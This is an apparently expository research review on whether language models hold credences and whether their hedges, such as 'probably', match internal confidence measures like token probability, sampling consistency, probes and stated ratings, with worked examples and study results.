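We can compare a model's hedges with how often it is right without a theory of what it believes, but we need one to ask whether "probably" matches the model's own confidence, because the model must have some confidence for the word to match. In a person, that confidence would be a credence. Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models: researchers who attribute them mean it literally, it is plausible but unproven that models have them, and the usual methods of measuring them may not track them.

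### Why a model might have credences

"The model is 75% confident" could be shorthand for the model giving some token a probability of 0.75. But researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims that aren't about the next token, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The sentence could instead mean that the model can produce a useful number, whatever is going on inside it. Keeling and Street reject this second reading because many of the researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning would be pointless if they wanted only a calibrated number.

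Economists often treat a credence as a summary of someone's choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who study language models mean something stronger, a real internal state that helps cause behaviour, as credences do in people. A computer could have such a state if a state counts as a credence because of what it does rather than what it is made of.

The main argument that models have credences is that credences would explain some of their abilities. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment by typing "move left" and "move right", then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. A probe can also predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, which is some evidence for credences. Keeling and Street point out that the probe would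 work equally well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing. Keeling and Street also set aside models' own reports of confidence, because models learn to imitate the language of people who have credences.

### Token probability

The simplest candidate for a model's credence in an answer is the probability it gives to the answer's text. For an answer made of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, this is a product:

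p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, warn that this product does not measure how reliable the answer is, because it depends on the answer's length and wording, and many texts can express the same conclusion.

Suppose a model can answer the question about the town in five ways. For simplicity, each answer begins with a different token, and every later token has a probability of 1. The last column gives the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, which researchers often use to correct for length.

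| Answer | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| "It was founded in 1586" | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| "1586" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "In 1586" | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| "1603" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "1590" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most probable text is "1603", at 0.30, but the three texts that give the date as 1586 have a combined probability of 0.60. Correcting for length doesn't solve the problem, because the same date scores 0.20 as a bare number and 0.76 in a full sentence, where the predictable words raise the average.

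Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the surrounding text affects an answer's token probability. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer four sets of questions and state the probability that each answer was correct. They then calculated each answer's length-corrected token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer and stated probability fixed. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

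Which measure did better also depended on the prompt. With the bare question, stated confidence had a higher average AUROC (0.70) than token probability (0.57). With the original prompt, token probability rose to 0.76 and did better than stated confidence. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better measure clearly switched in eight by AUROC and in eight by ECE.

Most of the change appeared as soon as the prompt told the model to give only a short guess, so the original prompt's request for a confidence score was not the main cause. A likely reason is that a chatbot asked a question without format instructions tends to reply in a sentence, so it is unlikely to begin with "1586", however sure it is of the date. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When the models had to answer with a single letter, changing the prompt moved AUROC by only 0.04 on average and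 never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

### Repeated answers

Sampling consistency avoids much of the problem with wording by counting answers that make the same claim. If a model answers a question ten times and gives 1586 six times, 1603 three times and 1590 once, the consistency of 1586 is 0.6. But with only ten answers, that result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

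The count also depends on settings that the user chooses. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token. With the probabilities in the table, the model would then answer "1603" every time, and its consistency would be 1 even though that date has a probability of only 0.30. Another common setting, top-*p*, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, which also makes answers look more consistent. Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and leaving no tokens out.

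They still see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer reveals a credence. A historian who is 60% confident that an event happened in 1586 will give that date every time someone asks for her best guess, not six times out of ten. A model's answers vary because a program draws them at random, and it takes a further argument to show that the probability of drawing an answer matches the strength of a belief.

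Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread. The researcher groups answers by meaning, works out the probability *p(c)* of each group *c*, and calculates:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the ten answers, using each date's share as its probability:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 1.10 nats if the three dates were equally common. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the five texts in the table counted as five different answers, the entropy would be 1.54 nats, and the model would look much less certain only because it can phrase one date in three ways. Grouping usually requires a second model, and some answers can't be grouped cleanly, such as "the late sixteenth century", which is compatible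 with both 1586 and 1590.

Entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it can't be a credence in any one of them. If the other four answers had given four different dates, the consistency of 1586 would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be 1.23 nats. Consistency is the more direct comparison for judging "It was probably founded in 1586", while entropy is better suited to a general remark such as "I don't know much about this town".

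### The probability of "True"

Researchers can instead show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to the token "True", as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. This probability is about a single claim, so it isn't lowered when the model has several ways to phrase the answer.

But the words for agreeing raise the same problem. Suppose someone asks the model, "Was the town founded in 1586?" It gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to synonyms such as "sure", 0.20 to "No" and its synonyms, 0.12 to "probably", and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50. Adding the synonyms gives 0.60. Dividing that by the total for yes and no gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

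Keeling and Street criticize each method. The first ignores other ways of agreeing, and the second treats irrelevant words as if they counted against the claim. The third leaves out "probably", which clearly bears on how likely the claim is. But there is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 probability of saying "probably" with a 0.50 probability of saying "Yes", since the word and the number each indicate a degree of confidence. Rewording the question without changing its meaning, for example as "Is it true that the town was founded in 1586?", may also change the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the result even depends on whether the answer appears in the assistant's message or the user's.

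### Probes

A probe reads a model's activations, so it doesn't depend on which words the model would produce. To build one, researchers record the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels. For a new answer, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1.

That number estimates whether the answer is right, not whether the model believes it. If a model is sure of a wrong date, a perfect probe for truth would give a value near 0 even though the model's credence is near 1. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add that the labels introduce outside information, which makes it hard to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

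Some methods need no labels. *U-Space* uses directions in a model's activations that correspond to words for doubt and certainty, and measures how far the activations lean towards doubt as the model reasons. This measure, combined with the spread of the model's token probabilities, predicted errors better than established methods did. But a direction built from words for doubt might respond to text about uncertainty, such as a passage about historians who disagree, as well as to the model's own uncertainty.

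*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a search of models' internal representations for quantities that obey the rules of probability, so that a price rise and a price fall, for instance, don't both get 0.6. The recovered values were more coherent than the probabilities in the models' responses, partly because the search imposed coherence. The values also came close to the true probabilities, which is stronger evidence.

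### Whether the numbers behave like credences

If these quantities are credences, they should share some of the patterns of credences. A rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. Someone whose credences break those rules may accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if a town dates from before 1600, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't, spends 1.10 and gets back exactly 1.

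Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three models stated for future events. When they asked about related events in separate chats, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps their probabilities consistent across separate chats.

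Good results within a chat are only limited evidence of credences, because the model's earlier numbers are in its context and can shape the later ones. People also break the rules of probability, and we still think they have credences, so bad results across chats don't prove that a model has none. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends assigning the model one role and testing coherence within it, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree between roles. Tests on small sets of claims can also miss conflicts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's probabilities may be coherent for each pair of claims even if no single distribution fits all of its beliefs.

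Credences should also respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting passage. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence in whatever answer it gave rose from 0.925 to 0.986 when the passage supported the right answer, as it should. But it fell to 0.861 when the passage was irrelevant, which should have made no difference. GPT-3.5's fell further, from 0.851 to 0.714. Irrelevant passages also made the models' answers less accurate, so part of the drop may come from the models switching to answers that warranted less confidence.

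The measures also responded differently to evidence. When Kim and colleagues made a passage more reliable, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, stated confidence and sampling consistency both tended to rise, but token probability did not. Token probability therefore looks less like a credence than the other two, at least on this test.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities in base models with up to 14 billion parameters follow the theorem, which states how far evidence should shift the odds between two possibilities. In one example, the model read "I prefer reading social observers" and then completed "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The correlation between the actual and required shifts ranged from 0.48 for a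 small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Every model's odds shifted too little, and even that Qwen model's moved only about half as far as they should have. Imran and colleagues doubt whether such probabilities reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions. The example supports this doubt, because a model can predict which author a speaker will name without believing anything about the speaker.

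Newer models do better when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues had models identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The correct probabilities came from the model's own judgments about how well each animal fitted each answer, so the game tested whether the model was consistent with itself. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon drifted from the correct ones. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. So a model can have fairly coherent probabilities after reasoning, even if it had none before.

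### Choosing whether to answer

A credence should also affect what the model does. If a model can decline to answer, it should decline more often when it is less confident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They first measured each model's confidence from the probability it gave the option it chose, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline to answer.

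GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. It was as likely to answer as to decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and each ten-point rise in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence predicted its choices far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. This bears on the learned-manner view, because a model that declined purely by topic would not show that pattern. But confidence left most of the variation in its choices unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

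The figure of 77% reflects both confidence and caution. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and said it was better to be safe than sorry, so a less cautious prompt might have produced a lower threshold. In a later phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated limit. When the limit was about 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer even at a measured confidence of 80%. Either it was more cautious than instructed, or its credence was lower than measured. We can't tell which from its choices alone, because choices depend on how much an agent wants to avoid errors as well as on what it believes.

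To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from its average activations on high-confidence ones. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 7.0% when they added the resulting direction at full strength, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

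The effect is large, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a wide gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to decline. They also calculated that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from declining to answering. This nearly restates the result, because the model picks the option with the highest probability.

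Kumaran and colleagues also asked the four models to rate their confidence in their answers on a ten-category scale. These ratings correlated only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence measured from probabilities, and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. If the probability of the chosen option were the model's whole credence, the ratings should have added nothing.

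Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the decision, an observer who has that probability should learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient has the condition.

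In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, with GPT-5 tested at two levels of reasoning, the model's decision added information beyond its stated probability, though usually not much. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Some of this improvement could arise even if a single credence lay behind both responses. A stated probability varies from one run to the next, so a second response would add information, as a second reading from an unsteady thermometer does. The models that did well on this test didn't necessarily state more coherent probabilities, so a model can meet one requirement for a credence without meeting the other.

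### When the measures disagree

In the invented example, the bare answer "1586" has a token probability of 0.20, a sampling consistency of 0.6, and a value of 0.75 when the model is asked whether the answer is true. A "probably" read as 70% roughly fits the last two measures but is much too confident by the first. Whether a hedge is faithful therefore depends on the measure, and the same model could look honest in one study and overconfident in another that uses a different measure.

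The measures may disagree because each is an imperfect reading of a single credence. Some disagreements fit this explanation because they shrink when researchers group answers by meaning or restrict them to a letter. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar for the two kinds of confidence in their study. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered partly predicted both, and given the activations, neither measure helped much to predict the other. The researchers infer that both come from a richer internal representation. But the same activations could equally contain two separate quantities, one affecting which answer the model gives and the other affecting how it rates that answer. In that case "the model's credence" would be ambiguous, and a spontaneous "probably" might reflect one quantity while a requested "90%" reflected the other.

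The model might also have no settled confidence until a prompt produces one. The incoherence between separate chats is some evidence for this. If so, it would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model believes in general, but a smaller one for judging hedges, because a hedge appears in a particular conversation and only needs to fit the model's state there. In that case, researchers should measure confidence with the prompt that produced the hedge. Kim and Kang give the same advice for token probabilities when a model judges its own answer.

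Comparing the two copies of a model trained on documents about a fictional town would help to tell these possibilities apart. The second copy's documents gave conflicting dates. If that copy answered less consistently than the first, put a lower probability on "True" and declined to answer more often, the simplest explanation would be that a single credence was behind all three differences. If its answers varied more but it declined no more often, sampling consistency would be measuring something that didn't affect whether the model declined. A hedge that matched the consistency of its answers would then be weak evidence of what the model was prepared to act on.

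## Whether hedges follow the model's internal confidence

Most studies of faithfulness use sampling consistency as the model's internal confidence. It is an imperfect stand-in for credence, but it gives a faithful hedge a clear meaning. Yona and colleagues (2026) explain that "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They think faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. A model can't always determine whether its confidence is justified, but faithful hedging only requires it to detect its level of confidence, say 0.6, and choose words to match.

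### Scoring a response

The 2024 measure by Yona and colleagues extends to responses that make several claims. For a response with n claims:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness of the claim − internal confidence in the claim|

They measure internal confidence as sampling consistency over twenty more answers to the question.

Suppose the model gives 1586 as the town's founding year. Readers take "probably" to mean a probability of about 0.7, and "definitely" can count as 1. The table shows how faithful each wording is when twelve of the twenty answers agree and when all twenty do.

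| Wording | 12 of 20 agree | 20 of 20 agree |
|---|---|---|
| "It was probably founded in 1586" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "It was definitely founded in 1586" | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Safe claims can raise the score of a longer response. Suppose the model writes "The town lies on a river. It was definitely founded in 1586." If it is sure of the river and has a confidence of 0.6 in the date, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the response scores 0.8.

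### Averaging over confidence levels

A model's average faithfulness depends heavily on how often its internal confidence is high. If a model never hedges, each answer's score equals the model's confidence in it, so an average confidence of 0.9 gives an average score of 0.9. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands of internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. Under cMFG, a model that never hedges scores close to 0 in the lowest band and close to 1 in the highest, for an average of 0.5 across the bands.

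Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that never hedges, but a model with uninformative hedges can score higher. If a model wrote "probably" in every answer, its decisiveness would always be 0.7, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.29, and its cMFG would be 0.71. If it always said the chances were about even, it would score 0.75. Only a score above 0.75 guarantees some relation between wording and confidence.

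A low score doesn't rule out a relation between hedges and confidence either. Suppose a model's decisiveness rose steadily from 0.8 to 1 as its internal confidence rose from 0 to 1. The model would score only 0.6, but a reader who knew this pattern could work out its confidence exactly from its wording.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. Given a plain prompt, the models did not hedge and scored between 0.52 and 0.57, so a difference of a few hundredths on this scale means little. The models had reason to hedge, since the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. But the prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging.

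Some models scored higher when told to hedge if uncertain. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included four examples of good hedging. GPT-4 did better with the examples, scoring 0.63. A model that added "probably" to every answer would score 0.71, so none of these scores shows that the hedges followed confidence. Yona and colleagues tested this more directly by plotting decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation. The models often hedged claims they repeated consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

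In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the typical cMFG of state-of-the-art models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describe the link between expressed uncertainty and internal confidence as weak. These scores don't show how weak the link is, because models with no link at all can score anywhere in that range.

### Readers disagree about hedges

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim after seeing only the response, so it depends on the reader. Liu and Cohan reproduce results from a survey that asked people what probability they would assign to various phrases. The table shows six of the sixteen phrases, and "definitely" was not among them.

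| Phrase | Median | Range for the middle half of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |

The middle half of readers' ratings differ by at most 0.2 for each of these phrases, which is too little to explain why models that never hedge score so badly. But ratings of full sentences vary more. Tao and colleagues think a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. If the model's internal confidence were 70%, the sentence would score 1 under the 70% reading and 0.6 under the 30% reading.

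Tao and colleagues paid workers to rate how confident 10,000 model-written answers sounded. The answers were written with varying degrees of confidence, and each received five ratings. The researchers kept only ratings close to the average that careful workers gave for the intended level of confidence, which left about a quarter of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as 100% for answers that declined to name anything, but the filter would also have removed honest disagreement.

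Researchers usually have a language model rate hedges in place of a human reader, which introduces another source of error. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions that Yona and colleagues had used, and compared its scores with the remaining human ratings. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 7 points for their own small program, which was trained on human ratings. They also cite Belém and colleagues, who found that the numbers a model assigns to hedged sentences depend heavily on how probable it already rates the claim. A model that already rates it likely that the town dates from 1586 may therefore give "possibly 1586" a higher confidence score than one that doesn't.

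Liu and Cohan used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the reader. Its average scores for the sixteen survey phrases were close to the human medians, with 0.68 for "probably" and 0.71 for "likely", but its instructions included scored examples of five of those phrases. On 800 more varied texts, its scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.68. Gemini was also instructed to rate how assertive a sentence was, which is not quite the same as how probable its claim seems. In one of the examples, a scientific sentence containing "likely" was scored 0.267, while survey respondents put the word at 0.70.

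Errors like these make any relation between wording and confidence harder to detect. Even a model whose hedges matched its confidence perfectly would score below 1 if the reader often misjudged them.

### Hedges in the model's own sense

One could object that all of this judges a model's hedges by what people mean by them, and that the hedges could still be informative if the model used them consistently in its own way.

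Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase. They called this average the marker internal confidence. If a model's internal confidence was 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in three sentences with "probably", the value for "probably" would be 0.7, regardless of how readers interpret the word. They calculated a separate value for each set of questions and treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

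The prompt instructed the models to hedge "precisely" and to give only the hedged answer, which may have led them to hedge even when their internal confidence was high. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although none of its repeated answers disagreed.

Within a single set of questions, a phrase was a fair guide to the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan used one group of questions to give each phrase a confidence value, then compared that value with the model's confidence when it used the phrase on other questions from the same set. The average error ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the values came from a different set, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

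A model can have a low error even if its phrases don't distinguish between levels of confidence, because a model that is nearly always sure will have a value close to 1 for every phrase. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of its phrase values was on average 8% of their mean, compared with 8% to 29% for the other models.

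Qwen3-32B shows what happens to particular phrases. SciQ is a set of science exam questions, and SimpleQA, like PopQA, includes many obscure facts.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, ranking the hedges by the model's internal confidence gives the order an English speaker would expect. But the model is much more confident when it uses "possibly" in an answer about science than when it uses "probably" in an answer about an obscure film.

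These shifts can occur even if the model always uses the words in the same sense. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 60% of the answers in which its confidence is 0.5, and in 20% of those in which it is 1. On a hard set of 100 questions, half of its answers are at each level. Then 30 uncertain answers and 10 certain ones contain "probably", so the value of the word is (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 40 ≈ 0.63. On an easy set of 100 questions, only 10 answers are uncertain. Then 6 uncertain answers and 18 certain ones contain the word, and its value rises to (6 × 0.5 + 18 × 1) / 24 ≈ 0.88, although the model follows the same rule on both sets.

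Something like this probably explains part of Liu and Cohan's result, because for most models the phrase values were higher on sets of questions that the model answered more accurately. But hedges are still hard to interpret, because what a hedge implies about a model's confidence depends on how confident the model usually is about that kind of question, which the reader may not know.

### Whether the order of the phrases holds

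Even if the confidence behind each phrase changes from one set of questions to another, a model might keep its phrases in the same order, with "probably" always reflecting more confidence than "possibly". At first this seems to be the case, since the average rank correlation between sets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 0.68 for most of the other models.

Much of this consistency came from the sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded these sentences, the correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models.

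| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Most models distinguish fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but they don't choose consistently among hedges. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two exceptions, became more consistent without the unhedged sentences, so a stable order among hedges is possible.

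The low figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because rank correlation counts every swap, even between phrases that mean the same thing. Survey respondents gave "probably" and "likely" the same median, and Qwen3-32B used them at almost the same confidence. If the two swap places from one set to the next, the correlation falls even though readers get the same information. A fairer test would group near-synonyms and check whether the groups stay in order.

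An unhedged sentence doesn't always indicate high confidence. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, below the 0.81 for sentences with "most likely". A high rank correlation only means that phrases tend to keep the same order when ranked by confidence, which might not be the order a reader expects.

Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence may also understate the link between hedges and internal confidence. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each sentence was consistent with the model's other answers, and left the hedge in the sentence. "It might have been founded in 1586" is, strictly speaking, consistent with "It might have been founded in 1590". If Gemini judged the sentences that way, it would have recorded high confidence when the model kept changing its answer and hedging. In one case, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a man was born in Belgrade,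 and received an internal confidence of 1.00. Either the model hedged a birthplace it gave every time, or its other answers were too tentative to contradict it. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting the bare claim first, so that "Probably 1955" counted as contradicting 1961.

### Requested scores from 30 models

Numerical confidence ratings don't need to be interpreted the way hedges do. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers compared the ratings with the probability that the model gave to its chosen option relative to the others. Because the models gave these ratings on request, the results may not hold for hedges.

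The ratings barely followed the probabilities from one question to the next. The average correlation was 0.135, so a straight-line relation between the two would account for less than 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt. That figure is misleading, because the instruction-tuned models tended to have higher ratings and higher probabilities than the base models. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was close to zero.

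Tuned models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well than base models' did, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. But it followed their own probabilities no worse. The correlation on single questions averaged 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance. Tuning seems to have raised stated confidence without much changing how closely it follows the models' probabilities.

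The correlations are weak partly because the numbers bunch together. Smaller base models often gave a rating of 8 or 10 whatever the question, and larger tuned models often had probabilities close to 1. If a model's probabilities all lay between 0.96 and 1, the most accurate whole-number rating would be 10 every time, but the ratings would show no correlation with the probabilities. In the researchers' analysis, models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations but also larger gaps between rating and probability, so variety alone doesn't make the ratings accurate.

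Besides bunching together, the model's confidence ratings respond to prompt text that has little to do with how sure the model is. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened their correlation with the model's internal probabilities. Directly instructing the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether such ratings are useful. They sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano and picked the final answer by majority vote. Unweighted voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three phrases, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised accuracy to 75.3%, and weighting by a rating from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The prompts differed between the three versions, which may account for some of the gain. Still, a rating can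 apparently help to choose between answers even if it is a poor guide to a model's confidence in any one of them.

### Summarizing a spread of answers

A hedge attached to one answer leaves out the alternatives. If a model is asked for a founding date twenty times and answers 1586 twelve times, 1603 six times and 1590 twice, "probably 1586" doesn't tell the user about the other two dates. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe the whole spread of their possible answers, as in "It was most likely founded in 1586, but it could have been 1603."

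Their SelfReflect score measures whether a summary contains the same information as the model's sampled answers. The researchers take a fresh answer from the model and hide one word, such as the year in "It was founded in 1586." A second model guesses the hidden word after reading the summary, then guesses again after reading fifty sampled answers instead. If the summary is faithful, the two sets of guesses should have nearly the same probabilities. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better.

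Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. They compared a plain answer with three kinds of summary. The model wrote the first kind directly and the second after step-by-step reasoning, without seeing its other answers in either case. It wrote the third after reading twenty of its own answers. The table gives the scores of three large models in thousandths.

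| Model | Plain answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

The plain answer, which expressed no uncertainty, represented the spread of the model's possible answers better than a summary the model wrote unaided. Four reasoning models also did worse when they reasoned and then summarized than when they simply answered. The published version of the study, *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), also reports that explicit fine-tuning didn't give models the ability to summarize that spread.

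The score has no natural unit, so the small numerical differences in the table are hard to interpret on their own. For comparison, people's summaries of sampled answers from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90 on a subset of the questions, and the model's own summaries scored 88. Given sampled answers, the models could therefore describe their uncertainty roughly as well as people could, but they had no way to get that information without sampling.

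Kirchhof and colleagues found that in 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's unaided summary after reasoning offered several options although the model's repeated answers all agreed. These were about two thirds of the questions on which the repeated answers agreed. A plain answer gave only one option in the 46% of questions where the repeated answers varied. The prompt may have caused some of the extra options, because it asked the model to consider possible answers. A model that interprets this as a request for a list will produce one whether or not it is uncertain.

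The score is also better at detecting missing options than wrong degrees of confidence. In a check with summaries of known quality, it ranked summaries like "most likely 1586, but it could be 1603" above ones like "1586" in 95% of cases, but above ones like "1586 or 1603" in only 74%. The study is therefore stronger evidence about whether models can identify the answers they might give than about whether they choose correctly between "probably" and "possibly".

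### How much a hedge reveals

Qwen3-32B's answers on PopQA give a rough idea of how informative hedges are. The model's internal confidence averaged 0.66 with "probably" (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.50 with "possibly" (standard deviation 0.16). If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random "probably" answer has higher confidence than a random "possibly" answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For "probably" and "likely", the figure is about 55%. So a reader who knows the kind of question learns something from a large difference in wording but almost nothing from a small one, and a reader who doesn't know the kind of question learns less. These results come from only one model, which was instructed to hedge.

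The true link may be somewhat stronger than such figures suggest, because measurements of internal confidence are noisy. If a model would give 1586 in 70% of its answers in the long run, an estimate from twenty answers can easily be 0.6 or 0.8. This random error weakens any measured correlation. Sampling more answers is an easy way to reduce it, and researchers could then check how much the correlation rises.

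Sampling consistency can also miss a good reason for doubt. Suppose a model gives 1586 every time, but that date appeared in its training text only on one unreliable website. If the model hedges because something in its activations reflects the poor source, the hedge is useful, but it lowers the faithfulness score.

When a prompt asks a model to hedge, its hedges sometimes reveal a good deal about whether its answers are correct. Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if uncertain, and its wording then separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA with an AUROC of 0.82, up from 0.62 with a plain prompt. For GPT-5, the same instruction raised the AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence, so part of Claude's score may come from refusals instead of hedges. Even so, the difference between the two models is a reason not to generalize from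 one language model to all of them.

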